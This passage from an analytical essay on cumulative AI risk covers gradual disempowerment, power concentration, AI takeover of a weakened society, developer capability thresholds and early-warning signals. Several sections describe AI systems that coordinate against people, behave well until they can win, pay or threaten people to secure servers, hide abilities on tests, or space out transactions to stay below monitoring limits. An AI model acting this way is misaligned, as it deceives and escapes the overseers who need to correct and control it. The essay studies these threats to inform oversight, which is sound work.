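A collapse deep enough to end industrial society would also shut down the AI systems that caused it, because data centres need electricity, chips and technicians. In the small model, a society recovers from any damage below 50 points once new damage stops. Above 50 points it never recovers, but only because of the model's assumption that repair stops there.

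Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, doubts that social harms from AI would bring civilisation close to collapse, because over the last century or so it has been through world wars and dramatic changes in communication, lifestyles and values without seeming to come close. He considers mass unemployment and propaganda real concerns, but says he would probably still be working on poverty if they were the worst AI could do. But a century is a short record, and anyone looking back on it must live in a civilisation that survived.

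Kasirzadeh also allows a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated damage causes a catastrophe, though not necessarily an existential one. Interdependence supports this version well, because blackouts, food shortages and wars that spread across several continents could easily cause the ten million deaths that Sotala uses as his threshold for a catastrophe.

For the catastrophe to be existential, something must prevent recovery. Bales says a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war, which might leave no survivors. In two of his three main routes, civilisation continues but most people permanently lose their say in how it runs. In the third, AI systems seize control and may kill everyone.

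### Extreme concentration of power

Interacting harms could leave a few people, companies or countries with most of the benefits of AI, which they could use to gain still more. Autonomous weapons and surveillance would give rulers new means of control. Disinformation and distrust would make it harder to organise against them or to enforce laws against monopolies. Bales suggests that AI might weaken a state enough for a coup to succeed, then make the new regime very strong. The outcome could be a totalitarian state, a group of monopolistic corporations or a world in which a few nations hold nearly all the power.

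He expects widespread suffering could easily follow, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that a world under such control is unlikely to offer the flourishing people might otherwise have achieved. If that control lasts long enough, humanity loses most of its potential even without mass deaths.

The difficult question is whether a dictatorship would last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI might make one more durable than in the past. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their police and armies, and those people could refuse orders or join a revolt. Autonomous weapons would reduce this need, and AI surveillance might let a state stop a protest before it began.

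That would remove one common way for dictatorships to end, but rulers would still die, their heirs would still quarrel, and rival countries could still win wars. A single world government with an automated army might survive all this for a very long time. A world of three rival superpowers seems less likely to stay the same for centuries, because each has a reason to upset the balance.

### Losing control without a takeover

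In the route that Bales calls systemic control loss, people hand over one decision after another to AI because it does the job better, faster or more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of how this could happen. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people, and that AI could end that dependence.

People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because the systems need them, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without people. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Businesses make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because businesses need their work.

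If AI does work that people used to do, a smaller share of income goes to workers. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 10%. Workers earn two thirds more than before, but their wants have much less influence on what businesses produce. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If labour's share falls to 3% instead, workers earn half of what they used to, even though the economy is ten times as large. They may also have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. Disempowerment is absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

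Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need gave states a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to a rentier state, which gets much of its income from a resource such as oil and can give its citizens less attention.

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a more speculative argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that create ideas and pass them to one another would remove this limit. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Conversations with Sydney spread online and entered the training data of later models, some of which now imitate it after a few lines of prompting.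 The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading, so this is weak evidence that culture could spread without them.

Competition drives the change in all three areas. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Employers must also follow minimum wage and safety rules for human workers, while few similar rules apply to AI. Once people expect a machine to take over a profession, they have less reason to train for it, which makes the machine more necessary. In one simplified projection, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early gains would be a poor guide to later wages.

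Bales explains why the outcome could be bad even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Many systems would promote the narrow interests of one company or country, and their competition could waste resources on conflicts that leave everyone worse off. Others would pursue a measurable target, such as economic output, that only roughly matches what people care about. For example, the policy that maximizes output might be a highly polluting one that harms the people who live with it. Human institutions already have both faults, but AI could act on a larger scale and with less influence from human preferences.

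### Objections to gradual disempowerment

If the economy stops serving workers, a government can act as a check by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only move the problem, because citizens living on state payments would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. A company that profits from replacing workers can also use its money to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

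The tobacco case supports both sides, because the industry delayed regulation but many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that they may have done so because they still needed their citizens. So the case shows that money can corrupt other institutions for a long time, but not what would happen if governments no longer needed people.

States also look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners. Pensioners used to work and have working relatives, which may give the state reasons to treat them well, but they also vote, and votes would still count in an automated economy as long as elections remained free. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and has stayed a democracy, though it also taxes its citizens heavily. These cases suggest that a country with strong institutions before automation could keep them, and that needing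 people's labour is only one of several reasons states respond to them.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the claim about competition. They expect that poorly controlled AI will often make too many errors to be good business, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. If they are right, companies that keep people in charge will often beat those that don't. Whether that happens probably depends on how reliable AI becomes. Supervision pays for itself while it catches expensive mistakes, but if a system makes fewer mistakes than its supervisor, the supervisor is mainly a cost. Their objection is therefore strongest for the near future, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about a later period.

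Ownership also gives people influence. As long as people own the AI systems, the profits belong to them, and they will spend some of that money on things people want. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or a basic income might keep people prosperous, but they expect AI to make more and more of the economic decisions. If only a few people own the systems, the danger looks more like concentration of power than a general loss of human control.

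The step from lost influence to extinction is the weakest in the argument. If the economy grew a hundredfold, keeping everyone at today's standard of living would take about 1% of its output. A society would need only a little remaining goodwill towards people, or a few owners who cared about them, to pay for that. But somebody would have to decide to pay, and the supply of land wouldn't grow a hundredfold with the economy.

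Whether the milder outcome would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on how that term is defined. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny, as an existential catastrophe. They don't count a loss of control, in which AI holds political power but leaves people much freedom in their private lives. Kulveit and colleagues would count even a comfortable life without influence as an enormous loss of potential. Someone could therefore accept their whole account of relative disempowerment and still deny that it describes an existential catastrophe.

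### Takeover of a weakened society

Bales's third route ends with AI systems seizing control. He notes that AI might never want power badly enough or be able to seize it, and that people might use other AI systems to resist. He doesn't offer a new argument for takeover, but he thinks these reasons for doubt are less convincing if society is already in crisis.

By the time accumulated damage has weakened a society, governments and companies may have given AI systems a great deal of power, including control of weapons. The society would also struggle to recognise a takeover and organise a response. Under both conditions, an AI would need less capability to take over, and less ambition to try, because the attempt would be less risky. For example, an AI that would gain one unit of whatever it values by succeeding and lose nine by failing has a reason to try only if its chance of success is above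 90%. If weaker resistance raises that chance from 50% to 95%, a cautious system that would not have challenged a healthy society now has a reason to act.

Concentrated power could make a takeover easier still, because an attacker has fewer opponents to defeat. Bales cites a historian's suggestion that the Spanish found it easier to conquer parts of South America, where power was concentrated, than North America, where it was spread out. Bales also doubts that a crisis would make people wary enough of AI to outweigh the damage to their ability to respond.

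### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky argues that AI wouldn't need superhuman intelligence to defeat humanity, or even a society in crisis. He imagines that around 2036 a company builds one AI system that can do roughly anything a person can do while working remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. The number of copies that the company could then run for a year is

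$$N = \frac{\text{computing power used for training}}{\text{computing power needed to run one copy for a year}}$$

Using estimates from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he puts $N$ at several hundred million, which is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on each. In its introduction to an interview with him, 80,000 Hours raises the possibility of tens or hundreds of billions of human-level machines, given enough hardware.

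A single copy of the AI would threaten civilisation no more than one clever office worker does. The danger comes from the size of the group. Karnofsky takes it as a premise that the copies work together against people, and leaves the reasons to later essays. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that the argument assumes the whole population can coordinate fluidly, perhaps better than any human group could.

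This is a serious gap, because teams of today's agents often coordinate poorly. Hundreds of millions of workers who get in one another's way would be much less dangerous than one would expect from their number. Copies of one model may coordinate better, but they also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may fool all of them.

People could also switch off the computers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, particularly if most of their servers were in a few places. He expects them to look for somewhere safe first, for instance by paying or threatening people to rent property and servers for them. They might behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as people planning a revolution often do. Different companies would own different systems, but he thinks this would be little protection if the systems preferred one another's goals to ours. So his argument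 is a good reason to think that a coordinated population of human-level AIs would be dangerous, but a much weaker reason to expect them to coordinate.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups have sometimes defeated much larger ones. In an article for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) describes three conquests from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque took key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Cortés landed with about one soldier for every thousand in the Aztec capital. He had defied his superiors and also had to defeat an army they sent to arrest him.

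Kokotajlo thinks the invaders had better technology and strategy, but not overwhelmingly so. Their horses, steel and guns gave them an advantage, though their opponents could still kill them. Their strategy benefited from experience. The Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts along the African coast, and Pizarro interviewed Cortés before he set out. The Incas, who knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, let Pizarro through their defences, and their emperor's party walked unarmed into his ambush. By analogy, an AI with a moderate lead in planning and technology might take over without godlike powers.

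Readers objected that disease was mostly responsible for the European conquests in the Americas. Europeans brought smallpox and other infections to which people there had no immunity. Kokotajlo added a caveat to his conclusion, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories and said his original claims had been correct.

*Predictions questions about conquistadors* gives some of Kokotajlo's reasons. He wrote down predictions before reading a 1,400-page history from the 1840s, then checked them against it. Cortés had controlled Mexico for several months before the epidemic arrived, and lost control after his men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival. The epidemic also killed many of his local allies. Kokotajlo concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease, and possibly more than 50%. Disease doesn't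 explain Afonso's success, since it gave the Portuguese no such advantage in Asia.

A commenter on that post warned against relying on such an old book and recommended more recent historians. On their account, Cortés and Pizarro destroyed new and very unpopular empires with the help of local allies, and for a long time most people in the region lived outside Spanish control. The Spanish did much worse against the Maya, whose power was already divided. The Portuguese held a few ports in India as one minor power among many, and achieved little in China or Japan. Kokotajlo replied that Mexico and Peru still count as conquests, because what matters is when the losers' last realistic chance to resist disappeared.

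A 10% chance of a world takeover would be alarming, but it is weak support for the claim that moderate advantages are usually enough. The comparison with AI is also loose, because the Aztecs had never seen a horse, whereas people build and test AI systems and own the computers they run on.

However, the objections about disease and allies support the argument for cumulative risk. If the Spanish won because epidemics, civil war, local allies, horses and experience all worked in their favour, then several advantages together achieved what none could have alone. And if small forces win only "in times of chaos & disruption", those are the conditions in which Bales thinks a takeover would be easiest. An AI could also find human allies, including people who hoped to use it against their own rivals.

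### A dispute about survival stories

A general framework for AI risk should allow for slow damage as well as takeovers. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues start with the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then list four ways humanity could survive. Science may hit a barrier that keeps AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or people may ban the research (a cultural plateau). If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals may not lead it to destroy us, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would.

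Humanity survives if any one of these four safeguards works, so the chance of destruction is the product of each one's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of those chances were 50%, the result would be $0.5^4$, or about 6%.

Cappelen and colleagues use "extremely powerful" to mean able to threaten humanity's survival, which need not mean superintelligent. They also consider "supernumerosity", in which millions of human-level AIs control much of the economy and many weapons. This danger is close to the one Karnofsky describes. They are less sure how to classify an AI that makes an already powerful terrorist group slightly more capable, and suggest that people might blame the resulting disaster on something other than AI.

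In a commentary, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that the framework leaves out accumulative risk. A technical plateau would stop AI from becoming much more powerful, but people could keep putting existing systems into banks, armies and governments until the whole arrangement became fragile. She compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen even if no single bank is strong enough to wreck the world economy. Over decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve and got through ordinary shocks by borrowing from one another, until reserves were so low that a shock could bring down many of them together.

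She thinks bans would also be less reliable against this kind of risk. Cappelen and colleagues hope that governments might ban dangerous research in response to an accident, but a system that absorbs shocks until it reaches a tipping point may not produce such an accident beforehand. The precautionary principle, under which people should avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm, has a related problem. If each new AI product adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, a regulator who considers them one at a time will approve them all, even though ten thousand such products together carry a risk of nearly 10%.

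Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to their critics that their framework can include accumulative risk because it covers thousands of years. If fairly weak AI systems caused human extinction over several centuries, they argue, those systems would by definition have been powerful enough to threaten survival, so there would have been no technical plateau. They also point out that slow and sudden dangers can combine, for example if AIs gather power gradually and then destroy humanity suddenly.

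This keeps the framework consistent, but it makes a technical plateau harder to establish, because one has to show both that AI has stopped improving and that existing AI couldn't cause a catastrophe over the long run. Suppose there is a 30% chance that progress stalls, and a 10% chance that the stalled systems would still cause a slow catastrophe. The chance of a genuine plateau is then 27%. Vredenburgh's objection matters more the larger the second probability is, but neither side estimates it.

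Vredenburgh also wants "existential" to include a future in which people survive with very low wellbeing because AI has taken most of the resources. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition omits this, but doubt such a future is likely. They ask whether competition for resources that gave AI a reason to push people down to subsistence wouldn't also give it a reason to push them below it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects competition to leave people miserable but alive, though it also makes absolute disempowerment look more dangerous.

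### Which routes need a decisive capability

A collapse like the one Kasirzadeh imagines can happen without a decisive capability, because a capability that can cause collapse only in an already weakened society isn't decisive. But such a collapse is also the outcome from which people are most likely to recover.

Systemic loss of control doesn't require any AI system to overpower anyone, but it does require AI to be better or cheaper than people at nearly everything. The abilities involved would therefore be modest only in the sense that none is sufficient alone. If progress stopped while people were still essential to the economy and the army, much of the mechanism described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would stop too.

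Power could become concentrated in a few corporations or superpowers that dominate the world, even if none of them could defeat all the others. A single dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would need something close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. People rather than an AI would hold that advantage, though, and they might have built it from surveillance, drones and propaganda, none of which would have been enough alone.

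An AI takeover usually still requires a decisive capability at the last step. Karnofsky argues that AI copies could together defeat humanity even when it is at full strength, so they have such a capability as a group. The exception is a takeover that succeeds only because earlier harms have weakened a society that would otherwise have defeated the AIs.

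## Whether anyone would notice in time

Most of the routes to catastrophe described so far would take years, so people might notice the danger and stop it. Some sceptics expect that they would. Others object that if nobody can detect the build-up, nobody can test whether it is happening.

### What the two doubts assume

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, points out that if AI became very useful for fraud, the first cases might lead banks to invest in detection, partly with the same AI, before losses grew too large. Many people expect a similar correction for AI as a whole. *There is no IQ for AI* summarises and criticises a version of this view in which AI passes easily recognised levels of ability, alarming incidents or "warning shots" follow, and coordination then becomes much easier.

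A bank can correct fraud because it sees the loss, knows the cause, bears the loss itself and has time to respond. A fall in public trust may meet none of these conditions. People can also act too late even when everyone can see the damage. In the earlier model of a society with four harms, damage grows more slowly each year until the eighth year and then speeds up. Removing one harm after ten years stops the growth. By the eleventh year, removing one is no longer enough, because damage has passed 30 points, the level above which a society with three harms can't recover. Removing two would still work after fourteen years but not after fifteen. The numbers are invented, but real damage could follow the same pattern, with the smallest remedy no longer working soon after the trend first looks bad.

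Researchers can measure parts of the process separately, such as how long hospitals take to recover from cyberattacks, so they don't have to observe the whole build-up or the final collapse to get evidence, as those who doubt the claim can be tested assume. They can also use hindsight and compare many countries, whereas a warning has to be right about one country in time to act. Cumulative risk could therefore be testable even if people get little useful warning of it.

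If gradual harm is plain enough for people to correct, it is also plain enough to measure, so no one can fully doubt both that it would go uncorrected and that it could be measured.

### Thresholds for single capabilities

AI developers mostly look for danger using capability thresholds, levels of a single measured ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its threshold policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next threshold. GovAI adds that laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on similar frameworks.

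In 2024 Karnofsky tried to put the choice of thresholds, which he called tripwires, on a clearer footing. He proposed six:

- helping a non-expert make and release a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state programme make far more damaging weapons of these kinds
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for the effect it has
- greatly strengthening a state's cyber operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws
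- automating or greatly speeding up AI research

To qualify as a tripwire, a capability had to have a plausible route to harm, require safeguards that are hard to build, and be something that might arrive soon. It also had to have some real chance of causing more than \$100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than \$10 billion, even after society had reacted. Karnofsky left out some candidates because another tripwire would probably give warning of them.

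These criteria select capabilities that are decisive or close to it. An ability that makes many harms slightly worse wouldn't meet them, because it wouldn't do billions of dollars of damage by itself. This is reasonable for a short list of abilities that justify costly safeguards, but staying below every threshold is only weak evidence that cumulative risk is low.

Karnofsky also proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that developers could run in practice. In one, an AI would have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Because such a test covers a whole chain of steps, it would detect small gains that multiply within one project. The tests that companies used in 2024 were much easier, and they stop being reassuring once models pass them.

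### Combinations in current frameworks

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one for the automation of research.

Each threshold has its own recommended safeguards, but some thresholds already combine several conditions. The sabotage threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for acting independently and deceiving people. None of these would be enough alone. The threshold for new kinds of weapon covers the whole process from design to release. Anthropic singles out AI research partly because automating it could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

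The policy also requires a risk report every three to six months, with an assessment of each threat and an overall assessment. It gives no method for combining the separate assessments into the overall one. One of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports has chapters on individual threats and a shared section on "acceleration dynamics". A commentary on the latest, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes four separate ratings, two of which had risen, though none was above "low".

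OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical. According to a commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology or chemistry triggers different safeguards from High capability in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against a model with harmful goals of its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moves persuasion out of the framework and leaves it to other rules, such as limits on political campaigning.

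Google's 2024 framework, which Karnofsky quotes, used "critical capability levels" of the same general kind, including the ability to help a non-expert develop known biological threats. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats four areas as systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Murray and colleagues note that the Code emphasises systematic modelling of possible harms, which leaves room to model harms that involve several capabilities together.

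These frameworks account for some combinations, mostly within one kind of threat. They are much weaker on combinations across threats or companies. Unemployment, inequality and the decline of public knowledge are central to Bales's argument, but they are not among the threats that Anthropic and OpenAI track or the four areas in the Code. Anthropic says that its policy doesn't cover every risk it considers important and that it studies effects on society separately.

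Thresholds can still work well for the dangers they cover. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of test results. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release as a result.

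But the measurements behind the thresholds are getting less reliable. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out its research threshold had become harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review, found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. By August, Axios reports, Anthropic was less confident about an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The company also disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its automatic filters for eleven months, according to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. If developers struggle to measure single abilities and check single safeguards, they will probably find it even harder to assess combinations.

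### Every ability just under its threshold

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI argue that the threshold approach doesn't measure risk at all, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether it is enough. They also object that it treats abilities in isolation and leaves out who the attackers are, whom they target and how an attack leads to harm. As an alternative, they point to aviation, where American regulators require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. This limit applies whatever combination of faults causes the failure.

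The earlier formula for expected harm shows what can go wrong. It multiplies the number of criminal groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the harm per success. Suppose a developer tests four abilities, each of which affects one of these numbers, and adds safeguards when any ability raises its number by 50%. A new model raises all four by 45%, so it passes every test. But expected harm has grown by a factor of

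$$1.45^4 \approx 4.4$$

If criminals caused \$50 million of losses a year before, they now cause about \$221 million. Another model raises one of the numbers by 60% and leaves the others unchanged. Losses rise only to \$80 million, yet only this model triggers the safeguards.

The developer could lower the limits. It would have to limit each number's rise to about 11% to keep the total increase below 50% when all four rise together. But it would then restrict many nearly harmless models that had improved in one way.

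Estimating the total risk directly would be better, although errors multiply too. If each of the four estimates could be 20% too high or too low, the true increase in the example could be anywhere from 1.8-fold to 9.2-fold. That whole range is above the 50% limit, so even a rough estimate would lead to the right decision, while four separate tests would not.

The example depends on the developer testing parts of the crime instead of the whole. A test in which people tried to commit a simulated fraud from start to finish, with and without the model, would catch much of the increase. But it would miss a rise in the number of criminals who try, as well as combinations of models from different companies, each of which might help with one part of the crime and pass its own developer's tests.

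Anthropic's rewritten policy answers part of the criticism by requiring its risk reports to assess the danger that remains after safeguards. But ratings in words, such as "low", can't be multiplied, so they don't show whether two low risks together make a high one. SaferAI's method is also limited, since Murray and colleagues don't claim that it works for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

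### Signs of danger in a network of agents

A network can become more capable without its agents getting better at individual tasks. In Imas and colleagues' model of teams, raising the agents' coordination skill from 0.75 to 0.9 nearly quadruples the total output of a team of the best size, even though each agent would score the same as before on a coding or writing test.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that a patchwork AGI, a general ability spread over many limited agents, may not arrive at a clear moment. They suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general intelligence. Overseers could track the hardest tasks the best groups can do and how often new partnerships between agents produce new abilities.

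Overseers could also map which agents work together. A stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information might be turning into what Tomašev and colleagues call an "intelligence core". It would be more worrying if the cluster suddenly became better at solving problems while also gathering resources. Methods exist for finding such clusters in human social networks, but agents, unlike people, can copy themselves. An agent can also be deleted and restarted or act through a stand-in, which makes it hard to tell whether two records belong to the same agent.

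Overseers would need complete records to do any of this. The proposal assumes a controlled market in which every agent has a permanent identity and every transaction is logged, but on the open internet, companies see only their own part of the network. Agents might also learn to stay just below a fixed limit, for instance by spacing out their transactions. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend changing the measures and keeping them secret, as financial auditors do.

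Puelma Touzel proposes a signal that could appear before agents settle into roles. In his model, roles form when the loop gain, the strength of the feedback between agents' records and their behaviour, passes 1. Below that point, feedback still exaggerates the small differences between agents. In the simplest version of the model, the variance of their records along a possible role is proportional to

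$$\frac{1}{1 - \Lambda}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the gain for that role. At a gain of 0.5 the variance is twice what it would be without feedback, and at 0.9 it is ten times as large. Whoever runs the platform could therefore estimate how close each role is to forming, and whether several are likely to form at once.

The signal works best if the gain rises slowly. If a platform changes how it pairs agents and the gain jumps from 0.6 to 1.2, the variance at the last reading before the change would be only 2.5 times the normal level. Puelma Touzel also notes that small samples make the signal less precise and that it describes only the conventions agents follow now, which may drift. Nobody seems to have tested the signal on a real network of AI agents. Even if agents did form roles, that would only hint at greater ability.

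### Kasirzadeh's case for many monitors

Tracking a whole society is harder than tracking a network of agents. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her hypothesis is too complex, since no one could follow or predict the effects of many small disruptions. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because people can use a theory that accounts for connections between areas to decide where to look.

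Kasirzadeh argues that researchers and regulators use separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks, which leaves gaps where risks can build up unnoticed. She proposes a network of oversight bodies that would each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Dangers from a single very advanced system would still need central control, similar to the rules that limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

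Sharing data could reveal risks that no single regulator would see. Suppose a health regulator finds that hospitals are taking longer to recover from computer failures, while a banking regulator finds that most banks have moved to one AI supplier. Each finding might seem manageable on its own, but if the hospitals use the same supplier, one flaw could disable both sectors when neither has much capacity to spare.

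The reply explains what monitors should look for, but it doesn't show that they would find it in time. Regulators had far better data than anyone has on public trust, and most still failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to set the critical levels herself and describes the search for early warning signals as an open question.

### Slower recovery as a warning

The best-known candidates for such signals come from research on ecosystems and the climate. Kasirzadeh cites a 2009 review by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which describes how many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point, because the forces pulling them back to normal get weaker. Slower recovery also makes each measurement more similar to the previous one, because the effects of old shocks last longer, and makes fluctuations larger, because new shocks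 arrive before the old ones have faded.

The model of damage and recovery behaves in this way. If $D^*$ is the level at which damage settles, the share of a small shock that remains after one year is

$$1 - r_0 + 2kD^*$$

where $r_0$ is the repair rate of an undamaged society and $k$ is the amount by which each point of damage lowers it. With the earlier values of 50% and one percentage point, the results are:

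| Harms | Usual damage | Share of a small shock left after a year | Time for the shock to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 year |
| 1 | 4.4 | 59% | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 10 | 70% | 1.9 years |
| 3 | 20 | 90% | 6.6 years |

The third harm more than triples the recovery time, and the fourth makes damage grow without limit. A society that measured its recovery time while facing three harms would have a clear warning.

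It would get no such warning if the third and fourth harms arrived together. The last measurement would then be 1.9 years, which hardly looks alarming. A single very large shock could also push a society past its threshold while small shocks still faded quickly. The attack on three continents in Kasirzadeh's story of 2040 might be such a shock.

Slow recovery can also be a false alarm. A society that repaired 10% of its damage every year, however much damage it had, would recover as slowly as the society with three harms, but it would have no tipping point. Slow recovery could simply mean that repairs are underfunded.

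Scheffer and colleagues warned of both kinds of error, and in ecology warning signs have appeared before some collapses but not others. Errors would be more likely with social statistics because there are so few data points. With twenty yearly figures, an estimate of the 70% in the table would typically be off by about 16 percentage points, making it hard to tell from 90%. Comparing hundreds of hospitals or towns over a few years would give much more data than following one country for decades, but it would reveal only local weaknesses.

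### Does gradual progress give warning?

Gradual improvement in AI may not reveal dangerous abilities long before they matter, though some people argue that it will. GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, launched in 2021, but for years agents that tried to write larger programs accumulated errors and did little to speed up experienced programmers. Between February and November 2025, these agents went from somewhat useful to doing much of the programming work, even though the later models were ordinary improvements on the earlier ones.

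A threshold in reliability could explain this. Suppose a programmer can do a job in an hour, or an agent can try it in 20 steps. Checking the agent's work takes 15 minutes, and if the agent has failed, the programmer does the whole job by hand. When each step works 90% of the time, the agent succeeds about one time in eight, and using it takes 68 minutes on average, longer than doing the job by hand. At 99% per step, the average falls to 26 minutes. Steady improvement has turned the agent from a waste of time into a tool that saves more than half the programmer's time. Abilities useful for crime or persuasion could cross a similar threshold.

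*Science fiction scenarios of AI's emergent behavior are likely to remain fictional* argues in response that the jump comes from the choice of measure. If a model has to get all ten digits of a number right, its success appears to leap upwards, but the number of correct digits rises smoothly, so someone who counted digits would not be surprised. Chess supports this view. Programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. By the standard rating formula, going from scoring 10% against a grandmaster to scoring 90% takes about 760 points, or about fifteen years at that rate, and anyone who followed the ratings could have predicted roughly when it would happen.

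AISI's 32-step attack is a more recent example. No model completed the whole attack until April 2026, but the average number of steps completed had been rising since the 2024 models, so anyone tracking that average had well over a year's warning.

Gradual progress gives warning if someone tracks a smooth measure and knows the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. AISI's testers knew that the attack had 32 steps, but nobody knows how many steps separate today's AI from most real catastrophes, or which combination of abilities would be enough. Smooth measures also stop working when models reach the top of the scale, as Anthropic's models have begun to do. A model might also hide what it can do, and OpenAI says it is still developing tests for deliberate underperformance.

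### Observations that would count against cumulative risk

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence against cumulative risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that cumulative risk is real, and that a real risk would cause a catastrophe in 1% of years. After ten years without a catastrophe, they should lower the 50% only to about 47%. Tests of the mechanisms can be much more informative. If slower recovery from shocks is 80% likely when cumulative risk is real and 20% likely when it isn't, a good study that finds no slowing should lower the same 50% to 20%.

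The claim about chains of steps would look weaker if AI kept improving at most parts of an attack while the success rate of complete attacks stayed the same, which would suggest a lasting bottleneck. Researchers could look for one by giving agents help with one step of a simulated attack, a different step, both or neither. If the success rate is 5% without help and 10% with help at either step, help at both should give 20% if the effects multiply and 15% if they add. Telling these apart takes many hundreds of attempts under each of the four conditions, which is practical with automated agents but hardly with people.

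Data on real crimes can provide another check. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures don't change, its makers can see that something is wrong. Better defence might explain the unchanged figures, so researchers would also need to record what defenders did.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) contains some of the necessary information. It covers misuse of the company's models from December 2025 to August 2026, and in it Anthropic tries to measure how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of attacks. Anthropic concludes that the danger is greater across the whole sequence of an attack than in developing exploits at scale, which fits cumulative risk. But the report covers only cases the company caught, and a fair test would compare them with similar attackers who had no AI. If nearly all the uplift came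 from one ability, a single decisive capability would be a better explanation than many modest ones.

There would be less reason to think networks of agents are dangerous if the best single agent kept matching the best teams, even on tasks where each team member had different information or access. Evidence against interacting harms would include combined losses that were usually close to the sum of the separate losses. It would also count against them if places hit by several AI harms recovered from new shocks as fast as similar places without those harms, and faster recovery would be stronger evidence.

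Supporters should say in advance which results they expect and by when. Otherwise, they could answer every failed prediction by saying the damage needs more time or is happening somewhere nobody has measured. For example, they could forecast that by 2030, hospitals in the most affected regions will take at least 20% longer to recover, which could turn out to be false.

Tests like these mainly provide evidence about whether modest capabilities and harms combine to do serious damage, but they can't establish whether a collapse would be permanent.

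## Why the risk is hard to explain

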